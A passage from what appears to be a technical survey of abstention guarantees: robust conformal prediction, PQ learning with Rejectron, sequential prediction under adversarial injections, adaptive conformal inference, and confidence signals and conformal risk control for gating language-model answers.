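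Making the sets too small is harder. If the attacker replaces ten random examples with very easy ones, the cutoff becomes the 80th smallest of the 89 genuine scores, and coverage falls only from 90% to 80/90, or 88.9%. An attacker who can see the scores and replace the ten highest can lower the cutoff to the 80th smallest of the original 99, which reduces coverage to 80%.

The operator could guard against this by using the 95th smallest score as the cutoff instead of the 90th. Even five well-chosen easy examples then can't reduce coverage below 90%, but five mislabelled examples are enough to push the cutoff to nearly 1. Making the prediction sets robust to test-time attacks also makes them more vulnerable to mislabelling. The single-run method calibrates at 96.3% for a radius of 0.25 and at 98.9% for a radius of 0.5, so mislabelling about 4% of the calibration data in the first case, or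 a little over 1% in the second, would be enough to force abstention.

Qian and Xing describe a 2025 method by Scholten and Günnemann that trains several models on separate parts of the training data and combines their predictions. They describe it as provably robust to both poisoned training data and altered test inputs. Each poisoned example can affect only one model, so if there are ten parts, three poisoned examples can affect at most three models. However, each model then learns from only a tenth of the data, which will usually make it less accurate.

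### Attacks that enlarge the set

Robust coverage does not limit how large a set can grow under attack. In the first example, the robust cutoff is 0.72. Suppose an input's labels score 0.30, 0.78 and 0.90. The set contains only the first label, and the gate releases it. If an attacker lowers the second score to 0.70, the set grows to two labels and the gate abstains. The coverage guarantee still holds, because adding labels cannot make a set miss the true one.

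The bound on the score shows which inputs are open to this. The gate is certain to release an answer under attack only if one label scores at most 0.62, so that it can't rise above 0.72, and every other label scores above 0.82, so that it can't fall to 0.72. Without robust sets, the limits would be 0.52 and 0.72. Raising the cutoff therefore keeps more true labels in the set but makes it easier for an attacker to add a second label.

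An operator can find a guaranteed minimum release rate within the radius by counting the ordinary inputs that meet these conditions. Calculating this rate requires the same score bounds as robust coverage, and coverage and set size alone are not enough. Researchers, including Bao and others (2025, cited by Qian and Xing), have also started to train models and design attacks with set size as the explicit target.

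## Abstention guarantees when test inputs may be arbitrary

The certificates in the previous section hold only within a perturbation budget, and real attackers often ignore such limits. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2019 study of spammers who got explicit images past filters with conspicuous distortions, such as a large coloured rectangle over part of the picture. Inputs can also change without an attack, as when a model trained on lung scans from before 2019 is given scans of patients with COVID-19.

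Goldwasser and colleagues drop the adversary's budget and allow arbitrary test inputs. In exchange, the system may abstain, and it sees a whole batch of unlabeled test inputs before deciding which answers to release.

### VC dimension

These guarantees still assume a limit on how complicated the rule behind the true labels can be. If the rule could be anything, the training labels would give no information about the label of any other input.

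The usual measure of complexity for a class of two-label rules is its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a rule for every possible way of labelling them. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

Rules that label a number positive if it is at or above some threshold have a VC dimension of 1. They shatter any single number, because the threshold can lie on either side of it, but they can't shatter two numbers, because no threshold makes the smaller one positive and the larger one negative. Rules that label one interval positive and everything else negative have a VC dimension of 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three numbers without the middle one. Rules that divide a plane with a straight line have a VC dimension of 3.

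Suppose the true rule belongs to a class with VC dimension $d$, and the test inputs come from the same distribution as the $n$ training examples. Then any rule in the class that fits all the training labels has an error rate of order $d/n$, up to a logarithmic factor, without abstaining. This bound fails when the test inputs may be arbitrary.

### PQ learning

Let $P$ be the distribution of the training inputs, $Q$ the distribution of the test inputs and $f$ the true rule. The learner gets labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled ones from $Q$. It produces a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs for which the gate will release the classifier's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues measure the result by two rates:

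$$\text{rej}_P=\Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S],\qquad \text{err}_Q=\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\ne f(x)\ \text{and}\ x\in S].$$

The rejection rate $\text{rej}_P$ is the share of ordinary inputs, drawn from $P$, for which the gate withholds an answer. The error rate $\text{err}_Q$ is the share of test inputs, drawn from $Q$, for which it releases a wrong answer. A PQ learner keeps the sum of these rates below a chosen $\varepsilon$ with high probability, whatever $P$ and $Q$ are.

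$\text{err}_Q$ is the number of wrong released answers divided by the number of test inputs, while selective risk divides by the number of released answers. If a gate releases 50 of 1,000 answers and 10 of those are wrong, $\text{err}_Q$ is 1% but the selective risk is 20%. A gate that releases nothing on $Q$ has an $\text{err}_Q$ of zero. To bound selective risk, the operator has to divide the bound on $\text{err}_Q$ by the release rate, as with prediction sets.

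### Finding a hidden interval

Suppose the true rule is an interval, with positive training examples at 4, 5 and 6 and the nearest negative ones at 2 and 9. The interval must contain everything from 4 to 6, and its endpoints lie between 2 and 4 and between 6 and 9. A gate that abstains in those two gaps makes no errors, whatever the test inputs are.

Deciding when to abstain is harder without positive training examples, as when a filter has to catch illegal images but has none to train on. The interval containing the positive inputs could then lie in any gap between neighbouring training examples. Abstaining in every gap would be safe but would withhold nearly every answer.

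The gate can solve this problem by using the unlabelled test inputs. It abstains in each gap that contains more than $k$ test inputs and answers "negative" everywhere else. The true interval fits inside one gap, so at most $k$ test inputs get a wrong answer.

The gate rarely withholds answers from ordinary users. With 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test inputs and $k=100$, at most 99 gaps can contain more than 100 test inputs. A typical gap holds about 1/10,000 of the training distribution, so the gate withholds answers on about 1% of ordinary inputs and gets at most 1% of the test inputs wrong. An attacker who knew $P$ could crowd inputs into the 99 widest gaps and raise the share withheld to about 5.6%. Halving $k$ would halve the permitted errors but double the number of gaps an attacker could close.

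In the same way, a batch exposes an attacker who repeats one wrong answer, because many copies in one gap look suspicious together even though each looks normal alone.

### Rejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, does the same for any class with a finite VC dimension:

1. Train a classifier $h$ that fits all the training labels.
2. Look for another classifier in the class that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
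3. If the two disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, abstain on every input where they differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and release the answers of $h$ on all remaining inputs.

The errors are few because the true rule $f$ is a candidate in step 2. It agrees with $h$ on the training examples and disagrees with $h$ on exactly the test inputs that $h$ gets wrong. If more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs still had wrong answers, the search would have found $f$ or another candidate that disagreed with $h$ even more, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

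The gate also rarely withholds answers to ordinary inputs. Each round removes more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. The withheld region is therefore a combination of a limited number of rules from a limited class, and it contains no training examples. Such a region is unlikely to cover much of the training distribution.

An ordinary training routine can do the search in step 2 by finding the rule with the fewest errors on an artificial data set. This data set contains each training example $n+1$ times, labelled by $h$, and each remaining test input once, with the opposite of $h$'s label. Disagreeing with $h$ on a single training example adds $n+1$ errors, more than disagreeing on all $n$ test inputs could remove, so the chosen rule agrees with $h$ on every training example.

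The attacker may know everything, including the training data, the true rule, $h$ and the algorithm. The only restriction is that they must commit to the whole batch before the gate chooses what to withhold.

### How much data the guarantee needs

With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, Rejectron achieves $\text{rej}_P\le\varepsilon^*$ and $\text{err}_Q\le 2\varepsilon^*$, where

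$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For intervals, with $d=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, 10,000 examples give an $\varepsilon^*$ of 13%, much worse than the 1% in the example above. A million examples give 1.5%. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights. For a class with a VC dimension of a million, reaching an $\varepsilon^*$ of 10% would take about 20 billion labelled examples, so the bound is of no practical use for deep networks.

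Apart from the logarithm, the rate is $\sqrt{d/n}$ instead of the usual $d/n$, so halving the bound takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this rate is unavoidable, because for every $d$ there is a class for which every learner's expected sum of $\text{rej}_P$ and $\text{err}_Q$ is at least a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$, even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs. When an attacker chooses the batch, the learner needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ training examples and as many test inputs.

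An operator who cares about total cost can do better. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, return to Chow's fixed price for abstaining. Their algorithm considers every rule that fits the training labels and chooses where to abstain so that the highest cost under any of these rules is as low as possible. If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs $c$, the expected cost per test input is at most

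$$c\,\|P-Q\|_{\text{TV}}+\frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}.$$

The total variation distance $\|P-Q\|_{\text{TV}}$ is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap. The first section's costs of 100 for an error and 5 for a review give $c=0.05$. With intervals, 10,000 examples and a distance of 0.1, the bound is about 1.1 per query in the original units, compared with 5 for reviewing everything.

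This result doesn't contradict the lower bound, because Kalai and Kanade don't separately limit how many inputs from $P$ the gate withholds. They also prove a version for attackers, in which the distance is the share of test inputs that the attacker replaced. The operator's loss is then about the same as that of someone who knew which inputs were replaced and abstained on them.

### Tests on handwritten letters

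Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. To build an attacked test set, they took 24,000 ordinary letters, found one misclassified image of each letter, and added 3,000 near-copies of each such image. Each copy changed one pixel of the original by at most 4 steps out of 256. A second test set mixed ordinary letters with capitals, which the classifiers had never seen.

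The experiments used a very simple version of the method, which trains a second model to tell training inputs from test inputs and abstains on those that look most like test inputs. With a suitable threshold, it abstained on few ordinary letters and left few errors among the released answers on both test sets.

The comparison method, SelectiveNet, uses only the training data to learn when to abstain. Its error rate was 0.8% on the capitals and a reported 76.8% on the attacked set. The second figure can't be the selective risk for the whole set as described, because half of the set was ordinary letters, which SelectiveNet almost never got wrong when it released an answer. It is probably mainly the error rate on the copies.

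The attack was easy to detect because it put 24,000 inputs at almost exactly eight points. The neural network got 1.3% of ordinary letters wrong, so an attacker could instead have found about 310 errors among the 24,000 ordinary letters and sent 77 copies of each. The simple version of the algorithm might have missed some of those, and the theorem covers only the full algorithm.

### What the guarantee assumes

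The labelling rule has to stay the same between training and testing. This holds for an image filter if the legal definition of a forbidden image depends only on the image, but it fails if the law changes.

The true rule must also belong to a class the operator chose in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the guarantee gets much weaker when this is only nearly true. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share $\eta$ of inputs in both distributions, no method can guarantee that $\text{err}_Q$ and $\text{rej}_P$ are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 5% when $\eta=2\%$.

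Rejectron's most restrictive requirement for use as a gate is that it needs a batch of queries. It must collect thousands before it can release any answers, while Papernot's gate processes each query as it arrives. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using Rejectron in retrospect. A platform could classify images immediately, then run the method once a day and send the images it abstains on to inspectors, though harm may already have occurred by then.

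The operator could instead keep the set $S$ from one batch and apply it to later queries one at a time. This works if later queries come from the same $Q$, but an attacker who finds an error inside $S$ can exploit it until the operator runs the algorithm again.

### Why the attacker can still force abstention

PQ learning limits how many inputs from $P$ the gate withholds, but an operator would also like a limit for $Q$. No absolute one is possible. If the test inputs have nothing in common with the training data, the gate may have to withhold all of them. What Goldwasser and colleagues can prove is

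$$\text{rej}_Q\le \text{rej}_P+\|P-Q\|_{\text{TV}}.$$

With a rejection rate of 1% on $P$ and a distance of 0.3 between $P$ and $Q$, the gate withholds answers on at most 31% of the test inputs. This bound can be loose when $Q$ differs from $P$ only in how common certain inputs are. Rejected inputs that are at most three times as common under $Q$ as under $P$ make up at most 3 × 1%, or 3%, of all test inputs.

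When the attacker adds strange queries to the batch, the model is right to abstain on them, but someone still has to review those abstentions. The attacker's queries can also make the model abstain throughout a region where a few honest users need answers, as in the interval example.

Those honest users may well be people the training data underrepresents. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such a gate may abstain at different rates for different groups, and that it gives designers an excuse not to collect better data. They say PQ learning should not be used for tasks such as classifying gender from photographs.

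### Faster algorithms

Rejectron relies on a routine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any data set, including one with contradictory labels. For many simple classes of rules, no fast routine is known. Any algorithm for PQ learning with no assumption about $P$ is believed to take time exponential in roughly the square root of the number of features, even for linear separators.

In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) avoid this by assuming that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. For linear separators and a fixed error target, their algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of features.

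The algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than on the training distribution. For example, a single feature with a standard normal distribution has an average square of 1. If an attacker puts 10% of the test inputs at 10, the average square rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. The gate can then abstain on every input above 5 or below −5, which removes all the attacker's inputs and fewer than one in a million ordinary ones. The algorithm repeats this until no polynomial of limited degree shows a large difference.

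They also improve methods that withhold the entire batch when they detect a shift. Earlier methods could withhold it over a tiny shift, which would let an attacker block everyone's answers with a handful of queries. The new version tolerates a moderate shift.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extends fast PQ learning to more complicated rules. The 2024 and 2026 algorithms both need the true rule to lie between two low-degree polynomials. The 2024 algorithm needs the average squared gap between the polynomials to be small, while the 2026 algorithm needs only a small average gap. For example, if the gap is 10 on one input in a thousand and zero elsewhere, its average is 0.01 but its average square is 0.1.

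The 2026 algorithm needs only the weaker condition because it compares training and test inputs separately for each answer the classifier gives. One class that benefits is DNF formulas, which join conditions with "or", and each condition joins simple tests with "and". For formulas of size $s$ on $p$ random yes-or-no features, the running time falls from about $p^{\sqrt{s}}$ to about $p^{\log^2 s}$.

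All of this is still theory about simple rules and tidy training distributions. Photographs follow no distribution for which anyone could check the assumptions.

### Queries that arrive one at a time

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, do without the batch. Their model has $T$ rounds. In each one, the system receives either a genuine input, drawn from a fixed distribution, or one that an attacker has injected, and nobody tells it which. It answers or abstains, and then learns the true label. The attacker can inject as many inputs as they like but can't falsify labels. The combined error is

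$$\text{wrong answers in all rounds}\;+\;\text{abstentions on genuine inputs}.$$

The system is not penalized for abstaining on an injected input. If it could not abstain, an attacker could make it wrong every time, even when the correct label depends only on whether a number is above a threshold. The attacker would always send a number from the range where the threshold might still lie, so either label would be possible.

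If the system knows the distribution of genuine inputs, it can do very well. For threshold rules, suppose the labels so far place the threshold somewhere between $a$ and $b$. A new input in this gap splits it in two, and the input's true label shows which part contains the threshold. The system computes the probability that a genuine input falls in each part, then answers as if the threshold were in the more probable one. If that answer is wrong, the threshold is in the less probable part, so the gap's probability falls by at least half.

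After 20 mistakes, the probability that a genuine input falls in the gap is below one in a million, and the system abstains on everything inside the gap from then on. Over a million rounds, at most one genuine input is expected to fall there, so the expected combined error is at most about 21, however many inputs the attacker injects.

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues generalise this to any class with VC dimension $d$. They replace the gap's probability with the probability that several random inputs form a set that the remaining rules can shatter. The combined error is then of order $d^2\log T$.

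### The price of not knowing the distribution

A system that doesn't know the distribution can't measure the gap by counting the inputs that fall into it, because the attacker may have put them there. For classes of VC dimension 1, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues achieved an error of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing the distribution. Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that a much lower error is impossible.

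The proof uses a large tree in which every node has at least $\sqrt T$ children. Each rule picks one path from the root to a leaf, labels the nodes on it positive and labels all others negative. This class of rules has VC dimension 1 because no two nodes can take all four combinations of labels. If one path contains both nodes, the lower one can't be positive while the upper one is negative, and if no path contains both, they can't both be positive.

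With $T=10{,}000$ rounds, the attacker picks a random path and divides the rounds into 100 blocks of 100. In each block, the inputs are random draws from 100 children of one node on the path, and only one of those children continues the path. One randomly chosen block contains the genuine inputs, and the attacker injects the inputs in the other 99.

All the blocks look alike, so an abstention falls on a genuine input with probability 1/100. If the system answers instead, its best guess is "negative" until the positive child has appeared. That guess is wrong with probability 1/100, and in more than a third of the blocks the positive child never appears. What the system learns in one block doesn't help in the next. Whatever the system does, each round therefore adds at least about 1/270 to the expected number of wrong answers and abstentions on genuine inputs, which comes to about 37 over the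 10,000 rounds. In general the total is of order $\sqrt T$.

A system given the distribution would identify the genuine block. It could abstain everywhere else without penalty and answer "negative" in that block until it made its one mistake. The attacker in this proof plans all the injections in advance, without reacting to the system.

Edelman and Goel also give a general method for learning without knowing the distribution. The system keeps a running total that measures how much the labels seen so far leave undecided, computed so that a few injected examples cannot control it. The system answers only if a wrong answer would lower the total by at least $\beta$. The total can rise only slowly, which limits the number of mistakes.

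For straight lines in the plane, when $\beta$ is at least $T$, the method makes at most $T^2/\beta$ mistakes and $\sqrt\beta$ wrong abstentions, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Setting $\beta=T^{4/3}$ makes both bounds equal to $T^{2/3}$. Abstention matters here because earlier work showed that an attacker who adds correctly labelled training examples can prevent reliable learning of such lines when the system must always answer. Edelman and Goel left the case of three or more dimensions open.

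*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) covers that case and many others with an algorithm that combines many weak learners. The algorithm works for every class with finite VC dimension, provided the attacker plans the injections in advance. For linear separators in any number of dimensions, it also works against an attacker who reacts to the system's answers. In the plane, its guarantee is weaker than Edelman and Goel's. It is not known whether every class with finite VC dimension is learnable against a reacting attacker.

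The last column of the table gives the power of $T$ (or its base-2 logarithm) for a million rounds, without the other factors.

| Distribution | Class of rules | Attacker | Combined error, without logarithmic factors except in the first row | For $T=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Any, VC dimension $d$ | Reacts | $d^2\log T$ | 20 |
| Unknown | VC dimension 1 | Reacts | $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 |
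| Unknown | Lines in the plane | Reacts | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Unknown | Linear separators, $p$ dimensions | Reacts | $p^{4.67}\,T^{3/4}$ | 31,600 |
| Unknown | Any, VC dimension $d$ | Plans in advance | $d^2\,T^{3/4}$ | 31,600 |

Combined error treats a wrong answer and a wrong abstention as equally bad, but the first section's operator assigns a loss of 100 to a wrong answer and 5 to a wrong abstention. Yu and Blanchard therefore study the two separately. For any $a$ between 0 and 1, they show that on some class of VC dimension 1, an adversary can force every learner to make either at least $T^a/32$ wrong answers or at least $T^{1-a}/2$ wrong abstentions in expectation over $T$ rounds. With a million rounds and $a=1/3$, a learner that makes fewer than about 3 wrong answers in expectation must make at least 5,000 wrong abstentions in expectation.

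Operators usually have a trusted sample from the distribution, which puts them between the two extremes. The algorithm for a known distribution needs exact probabilities, and Edelman and Goel note that estimating these directly would take about $T^{O(d)}$ samples. How much a smaller sample would help is also an open question.

These models also assume that the system learns the true label after every round. Yu and Blanchard show that nearly the same guarantees are possible if it learns the label only when it answers. A gate with human reviewers usually gets the opposite feedback, because the reviewers label the inputs on which it withholds an answer, and the answers it releases may never be checked.

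### Calibration against an adversary

If the true labels arrive, some guarantees require neither a class of rules nor a genuine distribution. The oldest, from *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998), concerns calibration. The paper treats forecasting as a game against Nature, who picks the sequence of events. Nature can defeat any forecaster who doesn't randomise by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise, so the forecasts are never close to what happens.

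A forecaster can defeat this particular trick by switching at random between 49% and 51%, because Nature can no longer choose the outcome based on which side of 50% the forecast falls. Foster and Vohra prove that a suitable random strategy makes the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as desired in the long run, on any sequence of outcomes. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that the best calibration error such strategies can guarantee in general is of order $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ forecasts, or about 0.01 after 10,000 forecasts, up to a constant.

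A gate predicts whether the model's answer is correct. Its operator could have calibrated confidence scores even if an attacker chose every query, as long as the attacker couldn't predict the random draws used to produce the scores.

Calibration alone is not enough, though. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of alternating rainy and dry days. Forecasting 100% on every rainy day and 0% on every dry day is perfectly calibrated, but so is forecasting 50% every day. Similarly, if the model's answers alternate between right and wrong, a constant score of 0.5 is calibrated but useless to a gate, like Score A in the first section.

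An attacker can make a gate withhold correct answers even when the confidence forecasts are calibrated. Suppose the model answers every customer query correctly, and the attacker sends an equal number of queries that it answers incorrectly. A forecaster that ignores the inputs and gives every answer a 50% chance of being correct is then calibrated, but a gate with a threshold of 95% withholds all the customers' answers.

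### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use feedback to adjust prediction sets. Split conformal prediction fixes the permitted miss rate $\alpha$ once. Their method replaces it with a working value $\alpha_t$ and updates that value after every query:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.005$, the step size in the paper's experiments, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and makes the next sets larger. Each set that contains the true label raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005, so nine of these cancel one miss.

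The proof takes only a few lines. When $\alpha_t$ is below 0, the set contains every label and can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ goes back up. When it is above 1, the set is empty and has to miss, so $\alpha_t$ comes back down. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up all the updates gives $\alpha_{T+1}=\alpha_1+\gamma\left(T\alpha-\sum_t\text{err}_t\right)$, and since the left side can't go far, neither can the difference between the average miss rate and the target:

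$$\Big|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \text{err}_t-\alpha\Big|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With $\alpha_1=0.1$, the right side is 181 divided by $T$. The miss rate could therefore be up to 18 percentage points from the target after 1,000 queries, but only 1.8 points after 10,000. This bound holds for every sequence of queries, including one an attacker writes.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility. Ordinary conformal intervals for the volatility of shares in Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive intervals kept their coverage close to the 90% target. A larger step size makes the method react faster to such changes but also makes the intervals fluctuate more.

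*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the ordinary one because it covers only the average over the stream. An attacker can exploit this. Suppose the guarantee allows a 10% miss rate, and 900 of 1,000 queries come from customers, whose sets all contain the true label. The other 100 come from an attacker, and their sets all miss it. The overall miss rate is exactly 10%, so the guarantee holds even though every attack succeeded. If each of those 100 sets contains a single wrong label, a gate that releases single-label sets will release all 100 wrong answers.

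The attacker can also use the updates to force abstention. Starting from $\alpha_t=0.1$, 23 misses in a row push $\alpha_t$ below 0, and the next prediction set contains every label. Returning $\alpha_t$ to 0.1 then takes 207 queries without a miss, and in the meantime the customers get larger sets and more abstentions.

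## Confidence gates on generated answers

A classifier's softmax value for the chosen label can serve as a confidence score. Language models, and vision-language models that answer questions about images, generate answers token by token and don't produce a single score for the whole answer, so the gate's operator has to choose what to measure.

### Why the probability of a text is not confidence in it

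The pieces are tokens, and at every step the model computes a softmax over its whole vocabulary. The probability of an answer $y_1,\dots,y_L$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}P(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The probability a model gives its answer depends on the wording. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.4, "It's Canberra" 0.3 and "The capital is Canberra" 0.2. These answers all state the same fact and their probabilities add up to 0.9, but the answer the model prints has a probability of only 0.4. Suppose another question asks for a year, which has only one natural wording, and the model gives its best guess 0.5. A gate that used these probabilities would score the year higher than "Canberra", even though the model put more total probability on Canberra being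 the capital.

An answer's probability also depends on its length, because it is the product of the token probabilities. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give an answer a probability of 0.60, while two tokens at 0.80 each give 0.64. The longer answer ranks lower even though each of its tokens is more probable. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities removes this effect.

Scoring only the final answer and ignoring the explanation causes other mistakes. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) describe a mathematics test case where such a score rejected the correct answer, $-(2+\sqrt3)$, and another where it accepted a wrong whole number. Their score, which averages over the least probable 10% of tokens in the explanation and answer combined, reversed both decisions. Across 36 combinations of model, problem set and length limit, though, this score and the plain average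 did about equally well, with each ahead in 18.

Even with a perfect correction for wording and length, a model may assign a high probability to a popular misconception that its training data repeat, because it learned which text is likely to come next.

### Six confidence signals

Researchers have therefore tried several other signals.

| Signal | How the system computes it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
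| Token likelihood | Average the log probabilities of the answer's tokens | Nothing beyond the original run |
| Self-evaluation, or P(True) | Show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and read off the probability of "yes" | One more short run |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model to write down how confident it is | One more short run |
| Hidden-state probe | Train a small classifier to predict correctness from the model's internal outputs | Access to those outputs, and labelled answers |
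| Semantic entropy | Sample several answers, group them by meaning and measure how much they disagree | Many runs, and a way to compare meanings |
| Separate verifier | Give the question and the answer to another model and ask whether the answer is correct | A second model |

A model's self-evaluation becomes a probability of being correct only after someone recalibrates it on labelled questions, as Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*.

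Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and others introduced in 2023, deals directly with the wording problem. If a share $p_m$ of the sampled answers has meaning $m$, then

$$H=-\sum_m p_m\ln p_m.$$

Suppose the system asks the model for the capital of Australia ten times. Seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.80. If all ten answers meant Canberra, it would be 0, however they were worded. Treating ten different wordings as ten different answers would instead give ln 10, or 2.30, the same as for ten answers that contradict each other.

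A model that answers "Sydney" all ten times also has a semantic entropy of 0. The signal therefore detects only errors that vary from sample to sample.

### How well the signals work without an attack

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared token likelihood, self-evaluation, semantic entropy and a hidden-state probe. They used three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three collections of factual questions. In one test, they fixed the release rate and measured the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong, which averaged 59% for token likelihood and 85% for semantic entropy.

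This difference greatly affects how many wrong answers the gate releases. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and the gate withholds 300 answers. If 59% of the withheld answers are wrong, 223 errors remain among the 700 released answers, a selective risk of 32%. If 85% are wrong, 145 errors remain, a risk of 21%.

In further tests on models trained for accuracy, all three other signals ranked answers better than token likelihood did. The probe was the most consistently strong, although semantic entropy beat it on two of the three question collections for one model. The probe also takes less compute to run, since it adds only a small classifier to each query, but training it requires labeled answers.

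An alternative to a gate is to train the model to say when it doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL, which gives the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. About 84% of its abstentions replaced answers that would have been wrong, no better than the gate based on semantic entropy. But TruthRL made fewer errors overall, because the same training had made its answers more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model for accuracy alone and added a probe-based gate, the mean selective risk was 26.0%, compared with 26.9% for TruthRL at the same release rates.

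An operator can also change the gate's release rate by adjusting its threshold, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed its release rate by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. But an operator who trains a model further has to check the gate again. Accuracy training considerably weakened several of the signals for one of the three models, although a probe refitted after training still worked well.

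A model's stated confidence can help even when it is crude. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) has the model list the information it needs for a question and rate its support for each item from 0 to 1. The model answers only if the average rating reaches a threshold. Across eleven models and 817 multiple-choice questions, a threshold of 0.9 reduced wrong answers from 13.1% of questions to 8.9%, and the models still answered 87.6%. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 changed the share of questions answered by less than 1 percentage point, so these ratings can't be read as probabilities.

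Şenol classified 69% of the abstentions as lost value, but the gate is still worth having at the first section's costs of 100 for an error and 5 for a review. Per 1,000 questions, it reduces errors from 131 to 89 and adds about 123 reviews, which lowers the total cost from 13,100 to 9,515.

### Leaving the threshold to the model

An operator could also state the threshold in the prompt and let the model apply it. Moon tested this on twelve versions of four open language models. The prompt specified a reward of $t$ for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so by Chow's rule the model should answer when its probability of being correct is above $t$.

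The models abstained on 20% of questions on average when the threshold $t$ was 0.75. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have raised it.

The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy doesn't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where following the rule scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0.

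With a threshold outside the model, raising the threshold is guaranteed never to release more answers, but the gate's performance still depends on suitable data. When Moon recalibrated self-evaluation on one collection of questions and used it on another, the external gate at a threshold of 0.75 scored worse than offering the models the "I abstain" option.

### What conformal risk control can certify

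Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from missed labels to other losses between 0 and 1. This suits generated answers, which can be partly right. If a model has to extract every name from a document, for example, the loss can depend on how many names it misses or invents. The operator uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the average loss below a target.

The average can be over all questions or only over released answers. Chen and Li limit wrong releases as a share of all questions. With $n$ calibration questions and a target of $\alpha$, they sort the wrong answers from most to least confident and take the one at position $\lfloor(n+1)\alpha\rfloor$. The gate releases only answers with higher confidence than that one. With 199 calibration questions and a target of 5%, the position is 10, so nine wrong calibration answers would get through.

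In one test on difficult mathematics problems, the gate was set to release wrong answers to at most 6.5% of the problems. It released wrong answers to 5.8%, so the guarantee held. But it released right answers to only about 16.6% of the problems, so 26% of the answers it released were wrong.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies the stricter guarantee, which limits the average loss among released answers. If the average loss over all questions is $\mu$ and the target $\alpha$ is lower, then every valid gate must abstain on at least

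$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of the questions. Suppose a model gets 240 of 1,000 questions wrong and the target is 10%. Even an ideal gate, which releases all 760 correct answers first, can add only 84 wrong ones before the error rate reaches 10%. It has to withhold the other 156, or 15.6%, as the formula predicts. For a model that gets 42% wrong, the minimum is 35.6%.

This minimum doesn't depend on the confidence score or the amount of calibration data, so an operator can calculate it before building anything. A real score ranks answers imperfectly, so a gate that uses one will have to abstain more often than the minimum. Averaged over five of Kotte's models, the minimum for a 10% target ranged from zero for extracting structured data to 78% for one collection of factual questions.

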